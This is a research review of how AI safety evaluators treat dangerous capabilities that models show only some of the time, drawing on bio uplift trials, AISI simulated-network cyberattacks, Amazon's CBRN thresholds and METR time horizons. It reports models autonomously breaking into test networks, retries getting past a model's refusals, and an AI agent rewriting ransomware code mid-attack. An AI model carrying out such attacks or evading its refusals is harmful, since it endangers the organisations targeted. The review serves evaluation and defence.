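The second try narrowed the gap between the groups from two people to one. With only five people in each group, this could easily be chance. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, including between the two tries. But retrying should generally narrow the gap when people can complete a task without a model. Suppose each attempt succeeds 60% of the time with a model and 20% of the time without. After one attempt, people with the model are three times as likely to have succeeded. After five, 99% of people with the model and 67% of those without would have succeeded, so the model makes success only about one and a half times as likely. For a patient attacker,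 the main benefit of the model would then be speed. But if people almost never succeed without a model, retrying does little to close the gap.

Two people in the pilot, one from each group, passed every step, but the final analysis did not find the protein. Without that analysis, both might have gone on to the next stage of a longer project, not knowing that they lacked the protein.

### Why an average can hide a few successful users

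A threshold may concern the few people who could actually cause a disaster, but a trial measures the average effect on all its participants. Suppose models give one novice in a hundred a 50% chance of completing a task they would otherwise fail, and make no difference to the other 99. The average success rate rises by half a percentage point, say from 6% to 6.5%. A trial would need about 37,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If 77 people used the models, as in the Active Site trial, there is a 46% chance that the group would include nobody who benefits.

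Such an effect would add an expected 0.05 successes if ten people with harmful aims used the models, and 50 if 10,000 did. We can't learn the number of attackers from a trial.

Success in the Active Site trial depended heavily on the person. The same people tended to succeed at both assembling DNA and producing the virus. Nine people in the two groups combined did both, compared with about four expected if success at one task were unrelated to success at the other. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were also more likely to learn to grow cells, with the odds nearly doubling for each standard deviation in score. The completion rate of about 6% is therefore an average over some people with a fairly good chance of success and many with hardly any.

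Those successful users were about as common in the group with only the internet, so this does not show that the models made them successful. Hong and colleagues also checked whether the models helped some kinds of people more than others, such as those with more experience in biology or in using AI, and found no such group. But they could test this only for growing cells, and with fewer than 80 people in each group they could easily have missed a real difference.

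An average can also hide effects that cancel out. A model might help some people finish and mislead as many others who would have succeeded without it, leaving the number of successes in the trial unchanged. The gains could still outlast the losses, because people who were misled can stop trusting the model and go back to searching the internet, while people who learned something useful keep the benefit. None of these studies followed people for long enough to test this.

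To account for persistent attackers, the pilot study at Los Alamos suggests that the number of people using the model in a trial should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the trial should include at least 100 people with the model, because a success that occurs one time in a hundred would matter for such an attacker. This is a rough minimum, since there is still a 37% chance that a trial of this size would include no such success. Amazon has run a study with 527 teams, so larger samples are possible, at least outside the laboratory. The rule also treats a hundred people who each try once as equivalent to one person who tries a hundred times, which is wrong if success depends mainly on the person.

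*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that evaluators report uplift separately for different groups of users. A lone novice may gain information but still lack skill and equipment, while the review predicts that an organised group would get more from the same advice by dividing the work. It also recommends measuring separately how well people find information, plan experiments, solve problems, do the physical work and recover from failure.

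## What have cyber tests found about models that succeed only some of the time?

In April 2026, the best model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested completed an attack on a weakly defended simulated network in three of ten attempts. By December, two newer models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run. The period of occasional success seems to have lasted only a few months on the weaker network, and AISI never observed one on the stronger network. Neither network had security staff trying to stop the attack, so these success rates may not carry over to well-defended companies. But attackers are already using AI tools that don't work every time. British officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, most of them cheap, easily detected attempts to exploit familiar weaknesses.

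### From three attempts in ten to every completed run

AISI builds simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small company's network of about 20 computers. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network.

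Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

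Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a success rate, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But if the true rate were 30%, someone who could start again after each failure would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That improvement could be luck, because two versions that both succeed about half the time would differ by at least this much in roughly a quarter of such comparisons. There was stronger evidence of improvement on Cooling Tower, a simulated network that includes the computers controlling industrial equipment. The April version had failed there, getting stuck in the ordinary office systems, but the newer one succeeded in three of ten attempts.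 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 were close to completing the whole attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

AISI then needed a harder test, so it spent five months building Zero Energy, which represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. In The Last Ones, the designers had planted a route for models to find. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted route, so a model had to find one that the designers didn't know about. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

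AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that those two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what the public can do with them.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Simulated network | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
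| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

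Twelve successes in a row show that a model's success rate on this network is probably above 78%, by the same calculation that testers use for a run of failures. They don't prove that it always succeeds, but an attacker would rarely need a second attempt.

Once a model succeeds every time, its success rate can no longer show improvement, but its cost and speed can. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the medians were $168 and 15.4 hours, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50.

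### How long the occasional stage lasted

On The Last Ones, about three months passed between the first complete attack and the July results, which averaged close to all 32 steps. Some July runs may still have failed, since a model can reach that average by finishing most runs and getting stuck in a few. On Cooling Tower, one model failed consistently, but a newer version of it sometimes succeeded. AISI points out that a developer can therefore make a notable advance without releasing a new model.

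Models can move quickly from occasional to reliable success partly because long attacks have many steps. If a model had the same independent chance of completing each of 32 steps, a small increase in that chance would greatly increase its chance of completing the whole attack.

| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96% | 27% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |
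| 99.9% | 97% |

A small difference in per-step reliability can greatly change how often a model finishes a multi-step attack. A model that completes each step 99% of the time usually finishes, while one that does so 90% of the time almost never does. Tracking the average number of steps completed gives earlier warning than waiting for the first complete success.

Progress can be even more abrupt if a single missing skill causes most failures. A model would then fail every time until it gained the skill, after which it might succeed every time. This may be what happened on Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's finding that both Astra models treated the network as a research problem, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its networks before. If the only ways in required such research, a model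 that relied on known methods would have failed on every attempt.

But the results don't prove that models skipped a stage of succeeding only occasionally. AISI tested only three models on Zero Energy, all from OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Versions that OpenAI trained in between might have succeeded some of the time. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even twelve failures in a row would be consistent with a success rate of up to 22%.

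Other tests show a more gradual change between the same generations of models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
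| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

GPT-6 Astra was therefore still unreliable as an attacker on many tasks, even though it succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy. But these figures are averages over several challenges, so some challenges may have gone straight from never being solved to always being solved.

AISI's shorter tasks provide another way to estimate how long it takes models to go from occasional to reliable success. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024 for the best models. Suppose a model can complete tasks four times as long if it only has to succeed half the time. On that trend, the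 best models' success rate on a task would take two doublings, or a little over nine months, to rise from 50% to 80%.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved much faster than the trend. Both succeeded so consistently on AISI's longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, that AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely. A developer that plans to strengthen its safeguards only once a model succeeds regularly might therefore have months to prepare, or no warning.

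### How the attempt budget changes the result

Some of the unreliability in these tests comes from the limits that testers set. For its shorter tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so it can compare new models with old ones. Under this limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. A developer that saw only the results under the limit could have concluded that the model was unreliable on that task, when it only needed more tokens.

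The limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones is 40 times higher, but models were still making progress when they reached it. AISI expects they would do better with more tokens. The three successes in April may therefore understate how often Mythos Preview could have completed the attack with a higher limit.

The number of tokens per success also fell quickly. In April, ten attempts at up to 100 million tokens each produced three successes, or at most about 333 million tokens per success. In May, the model succeeded six times, which lowered the maximum to about 167 million. An attacker paying for tokens would benefit from the drop even though the model still failed four times in ten.

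Sceptics had reason to doubt that the early successes were worth the cost. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that a complete attack by Mythos Preview would cost roughly $2,900 to $3,500, including failed attempts. A human expert who needed 14 hours would charge about $1,750 to $2,625 and would be more reliable. The comparison depends on a guess about the cost of each attempt and on the attacker finding a willing expert. It was also out of date by December, when GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the harder network was about what an expert would charge for one hour at the rates Bowley used.

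Cheaper models let an attacker make more attempts for the same money, but this helps only if some of those attempts can succeed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, examines models whose weights anyone can download. A 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. Yet DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not among the best at hacking. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. If it lacks a skill needed for the next step, even a thousand attempts might all fail there.

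Low prices are more useful on tasks that a cheap model can already complete. Among shorter tasks that both models solved on every attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker looking for easy flaws could therefore search about 45 times as many systems with DeepSeek for the same money.

Retrying can also defeat an unreliable safeguard. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals. Developers of downloadable models can't ban users who keep trying. AISI estimates that the best of these models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, so a capability that companies restrict today may soon be available to anyone willing to keep trying.

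### What the simulated networks leave out

The Last Ones lacks the security staff and most of the defensive tools that protect a real company, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Zero Energy is closer to a real target because it has automated security controls and its design follows many standard defensive practices. But nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, so the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access for long. Zero Energy is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users. A larger network would give an attacker more ways in but would also be harder to navigate.

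A setup mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they started as if someone had already broken in. The mistake doesn't explain why the Astra models did so much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI plans to run separate tests for breaking in from outside and for moving around inside.

Even a small risk of detection at each step could greatly reduce these success rates. Suppose defenders had a 2% chance of noticing each of 32 steps and stopped the attack whenever they did. A model that made no technical mistakes would then finish 52% of the time. If the chance were 5%, the model would finish 19% of the time.

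Defenders can also change the target after a failed attack. In a test, the model makes all ten attempts on the same network, but a real company might spot the first attempt and fix the weakness before the second. If half of all failures led the company to shut the attacker out for good, an attacker whose model succeeded on 30% of attempts would have a 46% chance of eventually getting in, even with unlimited attempts. With a model that succeeded on 95% of attempts, the chance would be 97%.

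These omissions make the tests too easy in some ways, but other omissions make them too hard. AISI gave the models no internet access on Zero Energy, and it describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Real attackers can also take over when a model gets stuck. In a typical failed attempt, Mythos Preview completed about 18 steps, and someone with the right skills could have continued from there. AISI's count of complete successes doesn't include this partial progress.

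Many real systems are also easier to break into than Zero Energy. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

Real attacks were slow to follow the test results. In September, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still saw no such rise in early November, when the head of the NCSC warned that one was coming (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

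On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the agency's findings, described in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were combining automated tools that security professionals had developed to test their own defences with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to closed ones. These tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly, adjusted immediately after failures and cost little to run on a large scale. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen.

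The tools were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future versions might be stealthier. Detection matters little to an attacker who can move on to another organisation. Irregular's expected cost per success is most informative for this kind of attacker.

Some of these attackers were probably using models that could not have completed The Last Ones. In July, the best downloadable model AISI had tested got about as far on that network as Claude Opus 4.5, which never finished it. Attackers may have had better models by autumn, particularly through resellers. But a model doesn't need to complete a 32-step attack to be useful. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the incidents gave attackers a foothold that people or AI agents could continue from.

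This is reasonable evidence that attackers find unreliable tools worth using when they have many weak targets to choose from. It doesn't show how unreliable the tools were, because we can't tell from a rise in reported incidents how many attempts failed. A tool might fail against most organisations but work nearly every time on those that haven't installed a particular update. Noisy attacks may also be more likely to be reported than quiet ones. The attacks used familiar methods against poorly protected systems, so they provide little evidence that an unreliable model would help against a hardened target such as Zero Energy.

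A successful break-in doesn't always bring the attacker a profit. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a ransomware attack in which an AI agent rewrote its attack code in 31 seconds and carried on. But the agent may have invented the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it didn't encrypt the data in a way that would let the victim recover it. The victim of such an attack has little reason to pay, and may lose the data anyway. An unreliable model can therefore do serious harm even when it doesn't get the attacker what they wanted.

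## What success rate do evaluators count as crossing a threshold?

Evaluators have not agreed on what success rate counts as crossing a threshold. In Amazon's reliability test, the estimated chance that an attacker would deliver the weapon had to reach 7% for radiological weapons but 55% for chemical ones. METR measures performance on software tasks at success rates of 50% and 80%, while OpenAI's framework gives no figure. Evaluators also choose whether to count the average result, the best result or every task that a model solves at least once, and this choice alone can decide whether the model appears to cross the threshold.

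### From a score to a verdict

OpenAI runs automated tests on each new model that its framework covers. Before each test, it sets an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous capability. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews the results. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. If all the scores fall below their indicative thresholds, the group may end the inquiry there.

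An indicative threshold therefore works mainly as a screen. OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision (few false alarms) and high recall (few misses). Lowering a cut-off reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Unreliable capabilities are especially easy to miss if the score is an average, because a model that completes a dangerous task one time in twenty scores only 5%. Meta's cyber screening test reduces this problem by counting success within ten attempts.

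### Amazon's test of "reliably"

Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons is the only one of the five to require reliable results. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to quantify that requirement in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The Amazon researchers worked with Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, to recruit 527 teams of novices. In most cases, members must have passed at least one college course in the relevant science but could not have a degree in it.

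Each team planned an attack for a fictional character. In three of the four weapon domains, the character was a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people. In the nuclear domain, it was a smuggler with $75,000 who wanted to obtain and move material for a weapon. Nobody carried out any part of the plans.

Some teams used the internet without a model, and others used a pre-release model from the start. The rest wrote a plan without the model on one day and revised it with the model on another. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

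Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. Technical experts judged the science. Operational experts, who had studied or worked against terrorism and organised crime, judged whether the attacker could carry out the other parts of the plan without getting caught. Both groups also estimated the chance that the whole plan would succeed.

An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on an estimated probability. At least one measure had to meet both conditions for new plans and for revised ones.

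A model can greatly increase the danger without meeting this test. If it raised novices' chance of success from 0.1% to 5%, it would add only 4.9 percentage points. A model that made one plan in twenty almost certain to work and left the others unchanged would also fall short, because it would add only about five points to the average success rate.

Gupta and colleagues used three further criteria:

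- **Expert-level instruction:** experts had to rate at least 10% of the sampled material as equal to or better than an expert's teaching.
- **Technical instruction:** more than 70% of the model-assisted plans had to involve at least one instructional response from the model. The researchers identified these by looking for a word such as "procedure" together with one such as "gram", so nearly every plan qualified.
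- **Reliability:** the experts' average estimate of success had to reach the rate at which real attackers had succeeded in the past. The researchers used the lower of the technical and operational experts' averages.

| Domain | Material uplift? | Rated expert-level | Estimated chance of delivery (cut-off) | Estimated chance of mass casualties (cut-off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
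| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

Only the radiological domain met the uplift test, and it met all the other criteria too. In response, Amazon trained the model against the relevant requests and updated its filters. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the cut-offs.

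The paper contains several inconsistencies. It labels the reliability criterion C6 in its list of definitions but C3 in most other places. A note under the main results gives a 70% cut-off for C3, which conflicts with the appendix. The note probably refers to the criterion for technical instruction, which does have a 70% cut-off. If the cut-off for reliability were 70%, no domain would have come close to it. The group sizes add up to 531 teams, not 527. The paper also gives the number of experts as 67 in one place but lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts in another.

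It is also unclear how Amazon combines results from the different domains into one verdict. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with nearly 800 participants, which may be the same one. Nemesys Insights again found uplift in the radiological domain, but concluded the model was below the overall CBRN threshold. Yet Amazon's threshold refers to "a CBRN weapon", which suggests one kind of weapon is enough to cross it.

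### Past attackers as a standard

The reliability cut-offs come from historical records. One database contains 387 plots in which someone apparently intended to release a chemical agent. Attackers used an agent in 214 of these plots (55%), and 11 of the 387 (3%) caused at least 100 casualties. Attackers used an agent or device in 23 of 89 biological plots and 3 of 42 radiological ones.

None of those biological or radiological attacks caused 100 casualties, so Gupta and colleagues based the mass-casualty cut-offs on smaller attacks. They counted four biological attacks with at least ten casualties and one radiological attack with 50. For nuclear material, they used 23 known thefts or illegal transfers. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of them, which leaves four possible successes, or 17%.

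One advantage of this standard is that it covers models that help novices succeed as often as real attackers, which could be dangerous even if most of those novices failed. It also gives testers a reference point that does not depend on how the new model performs.

A plan can match the success rate of past attackers without being reliable. A plan with an 8% chance of delivering a radiological weapon would meet the standard, though few people would call that reliable. A plan with a 50% chance of delivering a chemical weapon would not meet it, because the cut-off is lowest where past attackers failed most often. This could still be a reasonable way to look for a change in the threat.

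Only about 5% of the historical chemical attacks in which someone used an agent caused 100 casualties. In the study, technical experts gave the average chemical plan an 11% chance of delivery and the same chance of mass casualties, so they apparently expected almost any successful delivery to cause mass casualties. The 55% cut-off therefore seems to include many attacks that were much smaller and easier than the one the novices had to plan.

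Some of the cut-offs depend on very few cases. Three of 42 radiological plots succeeded, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 19.5%. The model's 23% is above that range. Four of 23 nuclear cases succeeded, which gives a range of about 5% to 39%, so it is less clear that the model's 8% is below the historical rate.

The biological result depends heavily on which experts' estimates are used. Technical experts put the chance of mass casualties at 2.6%, below the 4% cut-off, but operational experts put it at 19.6%. For delivery, the operational experts' average was 25%, just below the 26% cut-off, and their average for revised plans was 29%. Using the lower estimate makes some sense because an attack has to overcome both technical and operational obstacles, but it also makes a finding of danger less likely. Even with the higher estimates, the biological domain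 would have failed the uplift test.

Experts who estimate a hypothetical plan's chance of success may be consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, so their estimates are hard to compare with recorded outcomes. Testers could check for this bias by asking the experts to grade disguised versions of historical plots. They could also compare the estimated chances of success for plans made with and without the model, since the same experts would judge both. The uplift test makes this comparison, but a model can also pass it on another measure, such as the accuracy of one stage, without making the whole plan more likely to succeed.

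Using past attackers as the standard could also make the threshold too high later. If AI helped more attackers succeed, adding their attacks to the database would raise the historical success rate, and future models would have to help people even more to count as reliable.

### Success rates in METR's time horizons

METR does not use one required success rate. Like AISI, it measures tasks by the time a skilled person would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

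A higher required success rate greatly shortens the horizon. The forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. METR uses a logistic curve, so these two numbers are enough to calculate the horizon at any other success rate.

| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 30 seconds |
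| 95% | About 4 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | About 12.5 hours |

Only the 80% and 50% figures are METR's. The others are less certain because they depend on the same curve holding beyond those two points. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

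Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* describes the 80% horizon as more useful for deciding how much work to give an AI agent without review. An attacker who can check the results and try again may care more about the 20% horizon, so no single success rate suits both purposes.

A model with a 20% average success rate may never succeed at some tasks, so an attacker can't assume that about five tries will be enough. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its score on these tasks could be about 33%, 50% or 67%, depending on whether testers count only the tasks it always solves, average its success rate across all tasks, or count every task it solves at least once.

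METR usually runs each task only six times, so GPT-5 may still be able to do some of the tasks it always failed. Six failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to 39% per attempt.

Newer models have much longer horizons, but the estimates have become less precise. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It does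 not give the success rate behind the working-week figure.

At that pace, a developer that waits for 80% success on tasks of a given length could start safeguards about a year and a half later than one that starts them at 20%. This assumes that newer models have a similar gap between the two success rates to GPT-5. GPT-5's estimated 20% horizon is about 30 times its 80% horizon, a difference of nearly five doublings.

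A cut-off in hours would also depend on how METR calculates time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as difficult for AI as those that take 30. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, so a small change in its measured success rate could move that horizon a lot. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), another reanalysis, found that accounting for people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, so the trend is more dependable than any particular horizon.

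### How the choice of measure can change the verdict

Suppose a company tests a model on ten dangerous tasks, with ten attempts at each. The model succeeds on every attempt at two tasks and on nine attempts at a third. It succeeds five, three, two and one times on four others, and never on the remaining three. The company decided in advance that a score of 50% would cross the threshold, but didn't specify how to calculate the score.

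| What the company counts | Score | Does the model cross? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved on every attempt | 20% | No |
| Average success rate per attempt | 40% | No |
| Chance of solving a task within two attempts, averaged over tasks | 49% | No |
| Chance of solving a task within three attempts, averaged over tasks | 55% | Yes |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | 70% | Yes |

The model and its answers are the same in every row, but the verdict changes when the company allows three attempts instead of two. An attacker who can make ten attempts and recognise a success could complete seven of the tasks, so the last row best describes the danger from that person. The average is more relevant to someone who has to rely on the first answer. If testers use an answer key to pick the best of several answers, the score may overstate what a novice could do, because a novice may not be able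 to tell which answer is right.

In Amazon's report on Nova 2.0 Lite, Krishna and colleagues give the best result from the model's low, medium and high reasoning settings for the biology and chemistry tests. This is a sensible way to look for the limits of a model's abilities, but it differs from trying several times at one setting. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, the model solved four (10%) without guidance and six (15%) with it. The higher score may better reflect what someone could do by directing the model, and the lower score what the model could do alone.

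Evaluators may judge a model to be below a threshold despite a high score. Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29% on a test of virology troubleshooting, above the expert average of about 22%, but Amazon judged it to be below its CBRN threshold. That threshold depends on what a novice can achieve with the model, which the test does not measure.

### What reports should disclose

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard under which developers should disclose most of the information needed to judge such choices. McCaslin and colleagues developed its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from companies, government, universities and civil society. The standard applies to automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but they believe much of it would also suit other tests, including those for cyberattacks. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a company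 could meet all of them and still use a poor cut-off.

To receive full credit, a developer has to state and briefly justify the scores that would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent. It also has to disclose whether it chose them before or after the test. Otherwise, a developer whose model scored 55% could then set the cut-off at 60%.

The two cut-offs need not be the same. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an easy multiple-choice test on which novices score 60%. A model that scores lower probably lacks expert troubleshooting ability. A higher score is only weak evidence of that ability, so the developer would need to do more testing.

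STREAM also recommends that developers report how testers sampled the answers (for example, whether they kept the best of several), what limits they set on time or tokens, the number of runs, and a margin of error. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and maximum scores to be the most informative in most cases. They argue that the maximum may deserve extra weight for dangerous capabilities because a single harmful answer could have serious consequences.

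Developers should also report how the score changes under different conditions. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a model averages 47.3% in the standard test and 52.6% with better supporting software. When testers also give it more resources and keep the best of five answers, its score rises to 63.7%. Because the testers changed both the resources and the number of answers, readers can't tell how much of the last increase came from the extra answers. A report on an unreliable capability should show the effect of extra answers separately.

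It should also show how successes are spread across tasks, since an average and a maximum don't reveal this. STREAM encourages developers to publish the full distribution of results but doesn't require it. Readers could calculate every score in the ten-task example from the number of successes and attempts for each task. If they also had the total cost of the runs, they could work out the expected cost per success.

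Amazon's study is unusually open about its cut-offs and the reasons for them. But its reliability results are averages without margins of error. An average success estimate of 23% for radiological plans could mean that most had roughly that chance of working, or that about a quarter were almost certain to work and the rest were almost certain to fail. The second would be much more worrying if attackers could tell which plans were good.

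Some of these details could help attackers. STREAM allows developers to leave sensitive information out of a public report if they give that information to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. According to Gupta and colleagues, no model report had met the standard's criteria.

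## What have companies done when they could not rule a capability out?

Companies have usually applied the stronger safeguards when they could not rule a capability out. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did it with ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and with Astra in August 2026. They did so because they were unsure what their test results meant and expected capabilities to keep rising. Neither company gave a low success rate as a reason. This caution brings many unreliable capabilities under full safeguards, because a capability is hard to rule out when a model occasionally succeeds. The main exception is novel biological and chemical weapons, where Anthropic judges its models to be below the threshold but acknowledges substantial uncertainty.

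### Claude Opus 4

In 2025, Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 was the baseline, and ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make CBRN weapons. The version in force that May let Anthropic keep a model at ASL-2 only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so the company had to show that the model was clearly below it, not just that there was no proof it was above.

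Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 describes an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 (a less capable model released at the same time) and 63% with Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4.

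Anthropic's analysis suggested that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3. That caution was reasonable with so few participants. Anthropic reports the averages for the internet group and the Opus 4 group with a range of plus or minus 13 percentage points each. If both could be off by that much, the true uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times.

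No model could have reached the upper cut-off, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have meant an uplift of only four times. Anthropic also gave an alternative cut-off, a raw uplift of 0.8, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible to reach too. The trial could have reassured Anthropic, but it could not have shown that the model was clearly above the threshold.

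Every participant in the trial ran into critical failures, so apparently none of their plans would have worked as written. Opus 4 helped people make partial progress, but the trial did not show that it enabled anyone to finish. Deloitte's biosecurity experts tested the model for three days and found that it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

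The other tests were just as mixed:

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First virology task, best score in five attempts | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task, success within five attempts | Same | 72% | 64% |
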